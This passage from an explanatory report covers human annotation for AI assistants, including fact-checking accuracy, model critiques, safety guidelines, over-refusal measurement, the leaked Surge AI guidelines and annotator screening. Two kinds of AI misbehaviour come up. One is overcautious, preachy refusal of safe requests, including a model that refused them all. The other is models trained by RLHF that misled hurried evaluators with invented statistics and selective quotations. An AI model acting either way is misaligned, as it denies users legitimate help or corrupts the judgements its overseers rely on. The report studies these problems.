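| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

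Assertive answers had the most errors according to the researchers and the fewest according to the crowdworkers. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the gap for assertive answers is probably too large to be due to sampling error.

A shortage of time seems a more likely main cause than carelessness, because annotators in the first experiment passed the attention check over 97% of the time. The researchers paid £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time an annotator had to check two whole responses for seven types of error, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters spent almost as long on a single sentence.

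Training can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 evaluators from Upwork three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and paid them $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

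Reinforcement learning barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made evaluators accept more of its answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was trained on judgements of this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The trained models invented more convincing statistics, picked out fragments of the passage that supported their answers, and contradicted themselves less often.

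The same thing happened with code. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the increase wasn't simply due to less effort.

The time limit also matters, because most people would need about 15 minutes just to read a 5,000-token passage, so the evaluators were relying partly on the model's account of it. Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters and didn't test longer limits or more skilled evaluators. Models they rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. The result is a warning about training on hurried judgements, but it doesn't show that careful checking fails.

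Later work suggests that practice helps. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters judged 75.1% of sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the pool of raters had more experience.

Quality control can also remove correct judgements. Wang and colleagues discard outlying judgements because the ones they inspected tended to be mistaken. Their example is an annotator who rates a response slightly helpful when four others rate it perfectly helpful. Most such annotators may well be wrong, but an annotator who lowered a rating because they alone checked a date and found it false would also be an outlier. Before discarding a low rating, a reviewer should check whether the annotator cited a source for it.

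### Help from model-written critiques

A model could point out some of the errors that annotators miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this on summaries of supplied texts. They asked annotators to find as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that another annotator had planted.

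Annotators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. They took slightly longer with help, mostly because they had more flaws to write up. The people who had planted the flaws judged about the same share of critiques valid, 71% with help and 73% without it. But annotators wrote more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4, while the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

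In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code, partly by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than other contractors who reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

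The model also reported nonexistent and trivial bugs far more often than people did. When contractors started from its critique and could delete or edit comments, their reviews were about as comprehensive as the model's alone and had fewer false alarms, though still more than unaided contractors' reviews.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator read the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second annotators re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Still, they show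 that "flawless" in a training set may mean only that one person found no problem. The researchers didn't test whether a model trained on the improved labels would write better code.

An annotator may also accept a false alarm because it sounds authoritative. Jain and colleagues therefore tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output to show raters. The system was more accurate than the raters overall, at 87.7%, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted raters.

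In a second round, unaided individual raters judged 69.3% of these hard sentences correctly. Those who saw the system's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, reached 73.3%. The quotations improved accuracy when the system's hidden verdict was right and did not measurably reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

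The best arrangement left confident cases to the AI and gave the rest to people who could see the evidence, with a majority vote deciding each label. It reached 91.3% across all 1,918 sentences. But in the later round, when raters had more practice, seeing the evidence no longer helped, and seeing verdicts with confidence scores made them less accurate. A developer who gives annotators such a tool should keep a group without it to detect when the tool stops helping.

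These results also suggest that the ban on language models could be relaxed. Annotators could use a model to find passages, then read those passages on the original site and reach a verdict without seeing the model's.

### Facts the model doesn't know

Even a true and carefully checked claim may cause problems in a demonstration. For example, a prompt might ask when builders finished a small village church. The annotator looks it up and writes "1387", but the model is trained only on the answer, not the source. If the fact was missing from the model's earlier training data, training will still push it towards that answer. The model may memorise the date. It may also learn to answer such questions confidently with a precise year, even when it hasn't learned the correct one.

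*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman and colleagues, tested this argument with closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. The researchers varied the proportion of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge. As it eventually learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly. Because the harm came late, stopping training early should avoid some of it.

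Later researchers have refined this result more than disputed it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) objects that earlier experiments mostly used closed-book questions and mixed different types of knowledge, and it tests the types separately. *Gradual Learning* (2024) studies fine-tuning on facts the model has partly mastered. It cites evidence that training on facts the model is likely to get right improves accuracy on test questions and preserves existing knowledge better than training on everything. Short factual questions differ greatly from assistant conversations, though, so developers can't learn from these experiments how many unfamiliar facts a set of demonstrations can safely contain.

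Annotators can't see which questions a model can answer correctly, so the developer has to find out, for example by asking the model the same question several times before sending the prompt to an annotator. If the model never gets the answer right, the developer can drop the prompt or add a source text to it, so that the demonstration teaches the model to use the source instead of guessing.

A third option is a demonstration that admits ignorance. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes earlier work which found that a fine-tuned model imitates the answers it saw in training for unfamiliar questions when it is asked another question it can't answer. If those answers were precise dates, it will probably give a date, and if they were "I don't know", it is more likely to say that.

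## Instructions for harmless answers

The developer has to decide which answers count as harmful and explain this well enough for many different annotators to judge answers the same way. Annotators can look up a date they doubt, but they can't look up whether an answer is harmful.

### The parts of a safety instruction

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-part scheme from OpenAI. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy gives the right type of response for each. The paper's simplified example covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, but a commercial product would need to cover many more areas.

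In each area, the assistant should refuse some requests and answer others. It shouldn't give instructions for a crime, but it can summarise a news report about one. It shouldn't write hate speech, but a moderator may need it to classify a hateful message, and a historian may need it to explain where a slur came from. The annotator has to decide whether an answer would discuss a harm or help someone cause it.

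A workable behaviour policy needs about four types of response.

| Response | When it applies | What annotators should reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The subject is sensitive, but the user asks for nothing harmful | A full answer, as for any other request |
| Answer in part | Only some of what the user wants would be harmful | The safe part in full, with a short reason for omitting the rest |
| Refuse | The user asks for harmful content | A brief apology and a plain statement that the assistant can't help |
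| Offer support | The user may be in danger | Sympathy and a way to get help, without any harmful methods |

Mu and colleagues' policy has no separate type for partial answers, but it does have rules about tone. Annotators scored answers from 1 to 7. In a simplified version of the rule for requests that the assistant should refuse, a short apology with a statement of inability scores 7. An answer loses a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, and any answer with disallowed content scores 1. A refusal that is both judgemental and long-winded would therefore score 5, even though the assistant was right to refuse.

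Even a detailed policy leaves room for disagreement. Mu and colleagues had people and an automated system assign response types to the same prompts. People agreed with the system on 96% of the prompts it marked for a supportive refusal and 90% of those it marked for a plain refusal, but only 85% of those it marked for an answer. Instructions therefore need many examples of sensitive requests that the assistant should answer.

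### A borderline request, step by step

Suppose an annotator has to score three answers to a user who writes, "I need to lose five kilos before my sister's wedding in three weeks. What should I do?"

Answer A sets out three weeks of near-total fasting. Answer B says, "I'm sorry, but I can't advise on weight loss. Wanting to change your body for one event can be a sign of an unhealthy attitude. Please consult a healthcare professional." Answer C explains that doctors usually recommend losing half a kilo to a kilo a week, so up to three kilos is a more sensible goal. It suggests meals and exercise, and advises checking with a doctor first if the user has a medical condition.

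The annotator first identifies the category, which here is health advice, and the main danger, which is eating disorders. General information about diet is harmless, but a starvation plan could injure the user. Nothing in the message suggests illness or distress, so the assistant should answer in part, by helping the user lose weight but not at a dangerous speed. The tone should be friendly and practical.

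On a scale of 1 to 7, A gets 1 because it contains the harmful plan, and C gets 7. B does no direct harm, but it refuses a request that the assistant could have met and criticises the user's motives without evidence, so it might get 2 or 3.

Small changes to the request can change the response, and the instructions should show them side by side.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| The user asks why people regain weight after a crash diet | Answer |
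| The user wants to lose five kilos in three weeks | Answer in part |
| The same user mentions taking insulin | Answer in part, and advise seeing a doctor before changing diet |
| The user describes signs of an eating disorder and asks how to eat less | Offer support |
| The user wants material that encourages other people to starve themselves | Refuse |

An annotator who meets a new request can then look for the closest example, which is easier than applying an abstract definition of harm.

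### One broad judgement of harm

Bai and colleagues had annotators provoke the model and pick the more harmful answer, but gave them no such table. If annotators saw B and C, many would pick C as more harmful just because its diet advice could go wrong. The reward model would then learn to prefer B.

Early in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score very well on harmlessness by replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than giving useful help.

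The task also taught the model what to avoid but little about what a skilful reply would look like, because annotators chose the worse answer each time and so moved the conversations in a harmful direction. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they planned to have annotators choose the best answer in future.

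When the researchers tried asking for the less harmful answer, some annotators made mistakes because they found it confusing to try to provoke harmful answers while rewarding harmless ones. A developer could avoid this conflict by having one group write the provocative prompts and another judge the answers.

A broad question about harm also has the same weakness as a double-barrelled one, because a single answer has to cover several issues. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes such a question, written for a model acting as judge rather than for people. The model must give one yes or no on whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives consequential advice "without modesty or care".

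### Separate rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, took the opposite approach at DeepMind, writing 23 rules for an assistant called Sparrow and asking annotators about them one at a time. The rules include "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not pretend to have a human identity or life history". Each rule is short, and an annotator can apply it without knowing the others.

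Under its rules, Sparrow may discuss general questions about biology and medicine, but it must not offer medical advice and should suggest a doctor instead. Another rule forbids assumptions about the user that the conversation doesn't support. Answer B breaks this rule by suggesting that the user has an unhealthy attitude, a fault that annotators might miss if they only looked for harm. The rules are less clear about answer C, because annotators could disagree about whether a meal plan counts as medical advice.

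The researchers gave an annotator one rule and asked for a conversation that might lead Sparrow to break it. The annotator then rated whether Sparrow broke the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", and the researchers discarded "unsure" ratings. They collected 14,576 of these conversations. The finished Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of test conversations.

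Training made Sparrow better at following most rules, but not those on stereotypes, microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias), insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons. Sparrow could search the web, and often found convincing pages that supported medical claims or even stereotypes. The researchers had collected less data for some rules to protect annotators' well-being. And many of the people who chose the best answers had never done the rule tasks, so they may have rewarded answers that broke a rule without realising it.

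A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The rule on medical advice had 1,168 ratings and the one on legal advice 1,022, about twice as many as the rule against threats, which isn't on the list of failures. Given the last reason, an easy precaution is to show the safety rules to everyone who judges answers, including those who judge only helpfulness.

Glaese and colleagues also ran something close to a fair test of broad against detailed instructions, which the projects in the earlier table lacked. Annotators rated the same conversations against specific harm rules and against one general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.53 for whether a conversation had broken any of the specific rules and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general one.

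The specific judgements were also better training data. The researchers trained one classifier that read the rule along with the conversation and another that only predicted whether a conversation was unsafe. Given a conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the classifier that read the rule ranked them correctly 85% of the time, and the other 77%. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

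Specific rules don't cover every harm, though. When annotators looked for any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no rule covered. But people probing for general harm seldom asked for financial advice, even though the instructions listed it. A developer can use specific rules for most of the work and a general question to find missing rules.

### Categories with a prescribed answer

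*Llama 2* (2023) describes a third design, which Meta used for its open models. Annotators wrote provocative prompts in three risk categories: illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. They also varied the method of attack, for example by using a false premise, misspellings, role play or a language other than English.

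Under the guidelines, a good answer should first address any immediate safety concern, then explain the risks to the user, and finally give additional information if possible. Annotators wrote only a few thousand demonstrations in this form before Meta switched entirely to comparisons, because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than those of the average annotator. Annotators still wrote the provocative prompts, but now chose the safest of several answers according to the guidelines.

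A fixed order makes demonstrations consistent and gives annotators something to write besides "I can't help". It suits emergencies, where a user needs the safety advice first. The wedding example isn't an emergency, but the answer would still begin with the risks of crash dieting, so the user would have to read a warning before finding any help. Meta also asked annotators to avoid several kinds of answer that users would find unpleasant, and it kept revising the guidelines as it found new risks.

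Meta reports that safety training didn't noticeably reduce helpfulness, as long as there was enough helpfulness data. It had about 900,000 helpfulness examples and 100,000 safety examples. But Meta measured helpfulness with its own reward model, whose scores might not reflect everything that would annoy a user.

### Preachy and overcautious answers

Mu and colleagues warn that annotators without precise instructions may produce data that makes a model overcautious or judgemental. In their own first attempt with human safety data, the trained model refused every safe request in the test set, although the annotators had spent months on similar work and had detailed guidelines.

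The fault was that the researchers told annotators to collect four varied answers to each prompt but didn't say how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal as an example of a bad answer. Only about a third of those prompts did. Across the safety data, which made up just 1% of all the comparisons, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model scored a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer.

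To repair the data, the researchers gave every safe prompt a bad refusal, taken from a list of about 50. The retrained model no longer refused everything, but it still refused too much. They compared it with a model that had no human safety labels and instead used rule-based rewards. In this method, a grader model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language". The total reward is

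total = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where r is the ordinary reward model's score, each φ is one of these probabilities (or a similar measure), and each w is its weight. If the weight for judgemental language were −2, an answer that the grader thought 90% likely to be judgemental would lose 1.8 points.

The researchers set the weights using model-written examples. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. The researchers fitted the weights to make each better answer outscore each worse one by at least a point. People had to label only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

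| Training data | Answers with no disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-trained model had a better balance but was less safe than the model trained on human labels. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, 96.0% of its answers had no disallowed content, compared with 99.8% for the other model. The evaluators in the table were members of the research team, although they didn't know which model had written each answer. The method also depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

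The rules and the annotators' guidelines had much the same content, so the result doesn't show that people can't follow safety rules. With rules, the developer could penalise an unnecessary refusal as soon as the model produced one, whereas with human data it could discover the problem only after training a model, and then had to repair the dataset.

More recent projects define preachiness explicitly. The instructions to human evaluators in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) count an answer as a refusal if it dwells on risks or ethics and gives off-target advice without addressing the request. They also count answers that look helpful but withhold the main information. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives a model judge a five-point scale of refusal. A partial answer with a useful safe alternative gets 2 and a plain refusal gets 3. The worst grade, 5, is for answers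 that moralise, scold or refuse even safe requests related to the original one. Human annotators could use the same scale to record that a refusal was correct but rude.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A standard example, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also uses, is asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Researchers usually measure over-refusal with collections of such prompts. XSTest has 250 written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000.

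*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on thousands of prompts from public collections. It found the classic over-refusal tests "close to saturated": current models now do so well on them that the scores barely distinguish one good model from another.

Over-refusal hasn't gone away, however. Mu and colleagues' model trained on human labels refused only 4.5% of the XSTest prompts they used, but 15.3% of safe requests in an evaluation that mixed those prompts with others from real conversations. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models running on an organisation's own computers refuse more harmless requests when their instructions place them in a criminal-law setting. Invoking legal authority also increased refusals, even though it might suggest that a request is legitimate. Courts need to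 discuss violence every day, so a developer should include borderline prompts from this kind of professional work.

Refusals have also changed in style, which makes them harder to count. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 72% were identical. Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons, so a simple search for "I'm sorry, I can't assist" would miss many of them.

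Different studies can put the same answer in opposite categories. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), some models responded to risky prompts by directing the user to support services instead of meeting the harmful request. The automatic classifier counted this as engaging with the request, so the models appeared less safe than they were. Under the evaluators' instructions in *Refuse without Refusal*, the same response to a harmless request could count as a refusal. An over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the study's definition of refusal.

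### The leaked Surge AI guidelines

Vendors rarely publish their safety instructions, but Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document that Surge AI had left open to anyone with the link. Surge had last updated the document, titled "Updated Safety Guidance", in July 2024.

Most of the changes allowed chatbots to say more. The introduction warned annotators that they might be misreading the rules or "overthinking it" if they were marking answers as unsafe that they personally thought were fine. The warning was meant to prevent over-refusal by having annotators check their reading of the rules against their own judgement.

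The guidelines used pairs of similar requests to distinguish discussion from assistance. A chatbot should refuse to tell a user how to break into an office building, but could explain in general terms how burglars do it. It should refuse to give instructions for making a 3D-printed gun, but could describe how manufacturers make guns. It should refuse to write a hateful essay about gay people, but if asked for a joke about them, it could tell one that wasn't insulting, because the user might want inoffensive humour.

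Annotators can learn the rule quickly from these pairs, but the two burglary questions differ mainly in wording, so a user who is refused can get around the rule by asking what "people" do. Whether the second answer is safe depends on how general it is, so annotators need an example of an acceptable answer as well as an acceptable question.

The guidelines were much stricter on health. Medical advice was "always prohibited", and annotators were to reward a standard disclaimer that told users to consult a professional. If an annotator defined medical advice broadly, the user with the wedding to attend might get only the disclaimer. Sparrow's rule is longer because it has an exception for general questions, which allows a useful answer.

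Surge took the document offline after Inc. contacted the company. A spokesperson said that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that the examples were intentionally provocative. It was last updated only a year before the article, which is hard to reconcile with the stated age, although Surge may have written most of the text earlier. Inc. calls the document guidance for contract workers but doesn't link it to a particular client or model. It is a good example of how a vendor writes safety instructions, but it isn't evidence of the rules used for any assistant on the market.

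### Who decides contested cases

Mu and colleagues assumed that the "relevant stakeholders" had already agreed on the policies, and did not study how to design them. In practice, the people who discuss the policies decide what the assistant will refuse.

Developers have good reasons to make this decision themselves. They are responsible for the product, and they can apply one policy consistently and correct a bad rule quickly. They can also hire specialists. Glaese and colleagues, for example, consulted a legal expert about their rules on medical, legal and financial advice. But a small group may not see its own assumptions, and outsiders can't challenge a rule they don't know about. Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave, but the public learned of Surge's guidelines only by accident.

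Even the list of categories can be controversial. Surge's guidelines told annotators to mark claims that AI will take over the world as unrelated to safety. Thomas le Bonniec, who researches digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that this omission reflected a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking. The instruction is defensible if it only means that users may discuss the subject freely. Still, the company decided what counted as a danger, and annotators had to apply that decision whether or not they agreed.

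Annotators from many countries could notice problems that a developer misses. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would have been useless to people elsewhere. The researchers don't say how many did so, but the case shows that an annotator's idea of a safe answer can depend on where they live. Laws also differ between countries, as Futurism points out in its account of the Surge document, so a rule against encouraging anything "illegal" means different things in different places.

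Many safety datasets can't show such differences because their annotators are too similar. Sparrow's annotators were all UK residents with English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree, and 81% were white. Bai and colleagues recruited most of theirs from a pool of US workers. The dozen or so annotators of the safety dataset in *AEGIS* (2024) all lived in the United States. High agreement in such a group may be due to shared background as much as to a clear rule.

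Recruiting annotators more widely doesn't settle the disagreements it reveals. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators come from a country where most people find a joke about religion unacceptable, and they all prefer a refusal. The other 30 come from elsewhere and all prefer the joke. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the reward model learns to score the refusal higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards refusing everyone. The result depends on how many people the vendor hired in each place, though nobody intended hiring to decide the question.

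A developer should record where each annotator lives and keep the individual ratings. Some differences between ratings call for a local answer, such as the right telephone number or an explanation of the local law. Others come from conflicts of values that more data won't resolve.

The public could help to decide those conflicts, and OpenAI's pilot studies for the Model Spec were a limited attempt at this. A public panel's decision has more legitimacy than a company's private choice, but a majority can be unfair to the minorities whom rules on hate speech are meant to protect. Few people would read 83 pages of guidelines, so the public could more realistically debate a principle, such as how frankly an assistant should discuss risky diets with adults, and leave the developer to turn it into rules. Annotators in different countries could then test those rules and report where they fail, for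 example when an assistant gives someone in Nairobi an American telephone number.

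## Choosing and testing annotators

Even detailed instructions leave much to the annotator's judgement, so the developer has to decide whom to hire and how to test their judgement before paying for thousands of labels.

### Six sources of annotators

| Source | Documented case | People | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team of contractors | InstructGPT | About 40 | Demonstrations, rankings and evaluations |
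| Crowd platform | Anthropic's 2022 assistant | About 20 did most of the work | Comparisons |
| Volunteers | OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 | 161,443 messages in 35 languages |
| The developer's employees | Databricks' Dolly 2.0 | More than 5,000 | About 15,000 prompts with answers |
| A vendor's pool | HelpSteer3 | More than 7,000 | Feedback on 81,642 answers, and edits |
| Credentialed experts | HelpSteer3's science and coding tasks | Part of the same pool | Feedback on 28,240 of those answers |

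A small team is the easiest to teach. Ouyang and colleagues kept theirs small so that they could stay in close contact with annotators who worked on the task full time. But a small team brings a narrow range of views, and one careless annotator can spoil a noticeable share of the data.

Bai and colleagues invited US workers with "master" status on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept a list of the best. They also hired people through Upwork, where they found that paying by the hour made it easier to encourage very high-quality work. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

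Volunteers are unpaid and can cover many languages, but they do the tasks they like. In OpenAssistant, writing opening prompts was so popular that Kilcher and colleagues had to draw lots to decide which prompts would continue. Of the 66,497 conversations, 52,159 were a single unanswered prompt. Publicity also affects who volunteers. Spanish was one of the two main languages, along with English, because prominent people in the Spanish machine-learning community had promoted the project.

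OpenAssistant checked volunteers' work after they submitted it instead of requiring an entry test. Volunteers earned points for each task, many of which depended on how other volunteers later judged the result. A "Trollboard" ranked accounts by the complaints and negative labels they received, so a few moderators could find the likely offenders among thousands of volunteers.

Employees already know the company and its products, and the company can easily secure the rights to what they write. In 2023 the software company Databricks had its own staff write the training data for Dolly 2.0, an open model, and offered prizes to the top 20 contributors. It could then release the data for commercial use. But employees have other work to do, and the Databricks staff averaged only about three items each. A software company's staff are also an unusual group and may ask more about databases than about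 childcare.

A vendor can supply thousands of people and send each task to a suitable group. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used Scale AI for tasks in English and Translated for other languages. The annotators came from more than 80 countries, but the mix of countries varied by task. On general tasks, 85% of those who wrote feedback were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. On coding tasks, the largest groups were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). Annotators in Mexico made up 3% of those who wrote feedback on general tasks but 44% of those who edited the answers. A developer who wants a broad range of views should therefore ask which countries the annotators for each task are in.

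For science and coding, the vendor required annotators to have relevant qualifications, such as a degree in a related field or software engineering experience. Its staff sorted the prompts by hand and sent the scientific ones to specialists.

### InstructGPT's screening test

OpenAI wanted annotators who could recognise harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates in four ways.

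In one part of the test, candidates flagged sensitive text, which the researchers defined as anything that could cause strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political content. The researchers had labelled the same items and looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels.

Raw agreement can be misleading here. If one item in five is sensitive, a candidate who never flags anything will agree with the researchers 80% of the time and pass. Contractors marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, so on an ordinary sample that candidate would score 93%. OpenAI built its test set specially, so it may have avoided this problem. A team copying the test could avoid it by making about half the items sensitive, or by setting separate pass marks for sensitive and harmless items.

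Candidates also ranked several model answers to customer prompts, again with a cutoff of about 75% agreement with the researchers. That is a high cutoff, since researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarization project agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and the annotators who passed InstructGPT's screening later agreed with each other about as often. Some of the researchers might not have met the cutoff themselves, unless the test used unusually clear cases.

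The writing part used a small set of sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced reply. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. The writing part is probably the hardest to pass by luck, but an average can hide a serious failure. For example, scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 average 6, and the 2 might be a reply that encouraged self-harm. A minimum score for every reply would keep an annotator from passing with such a failure.

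Finally, candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire people by demographic group, so it used the answers to assemble a team that could together cover many areas. But candidates can be comfortable with a topic without being skilled at judging it, and those who want the job have a reason to overstate their comfort. The researchers could have checked these claims if the flagging test had included examples about the groups each candidate named.

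None of the cutoffs was strict. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

It is unclear how much the screening achieved. A second group of annotators, who came from the same vendors but took no test and made none of the training data, agreed with each other more often than the screened group did, so the screened group's agreement can't be attributed to the screening. The test may still have been useful, because people who notice subtle offence may well disagree more than people who overlook it. To find out whether the screening improved the data, OpenAI would have had to compare how well the two groups wrote answers and spotted harm.

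Bai and colleagues used a much simpler test, judging candidates mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not on whether they picked the same answers as the researchers. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting discussions would also judge the model's answers better. Their annotators' agreement with researchers was well below OpenAI's cutoff, although the two projects measured agreement on different sets of answers.

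### How many questions a test needs

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses language models to imitate human annotators. To check it against real people, the researchers gave 34 Mechanical Turk workers a test of 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time.

A score on 25 questions is a rough estimate of how often a candidate would agree with the researchers on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

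standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 75% on 25 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/25), or 8.7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 17 points either way, so the candidate's true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. A more accurate method for small samples gives 56% to 88%. Since guessing gives 50%, the same score could come from an excellent annotator or from someone who does only slightly better than guessing.

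Turning the formula round gives the number of questions needed for a margin m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

| Margin around a score of 75% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 17 points | 25 |
| 10 points | 72 |
| 5 points | 288 |
| 3 points | 800 |

Most developers only need the test to pass good candidates and reject bad ones, not to measure each candidate's exact rate. The next table gives the probability of scoring above 70%, assuming the questions are equally hard and the candidate's answers are independent.

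| Candidate's true agreement | Chance of passing with 25 questions | Chance of passing with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% | 15% | 1% |
| 70% | 51% | 46% |
| 80% | 89% | 99% |

AlpacaFarm's 25-question test was good at stopping people who guessed but less good at stopping weak annotators. It would also have rejected about one in nine annotators whose true agreement was 80%.

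The right test length depends on which candidates the developer wants to tell apart. If it accepts a 5% risk of passing the weaker candidate and a 5% risk of failing the stronger one, it needs about 25 questions to distinguish 50% accuracy from 80%, about 54 to distinguish 60% from 80%, and about 220 to distinguish 65% from 75%. At a minute per question, 220 would take nearly four hours. A more practical plan is to use a short test to exclude candidates who are guessing, then give the rest a trial period of paid work that includes some gold items, whose correct labels the developer already knows.

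Adding test questions won't help if they differ from the real work. Dubois and colleagues had five researchers judge the same comparisons, then chose test questions on which most of them agreed. That gave the test a reliable answer key but probably made it easier than the job. The test also used responses from an older model than the one the annotators would be judging. In the main project, an annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. Some drop in performance is normal after any test, because some people pass by luck.

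A test also can't detect someone who tries hard only until they get the job. During the main work, the researchers compared each annotator's choices with GPT-4's and found one annotator who agreed with it only about 50% of the time. They stopped working with this person and removed the person's labels. The annotator may have passed the test by luck or stopped paying attention later.

A test based on agreement also won't remove a bias that candidates share with the researchers. AlpacaFarm's annotators preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. Some of those answers were no doubt better, but a developer can check for a bias towards length by including test questions where the shorter answer is clearly right.

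### Recruitment by AI interview

Vendors now recruit many more professionals. The news site bianet reported in 2026 that companies such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 supply AI developers with programmers, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists, who write difficult prompts and grade answers. Some have lost their jobs or can't find enough work in their own field, while others do this work alongside a full-time job.

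According to bianet, an AI avatar interviews Mercor's applicants by video. The system analyses the technical depth of their answers, counts words per minute and fillers such as "um", and uses pacing and enunciation to try to measure how logically they think. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. On Reddit, people with doctorates and experience of AI work complained that they couldn't get a contract and saw no pattern in who did.

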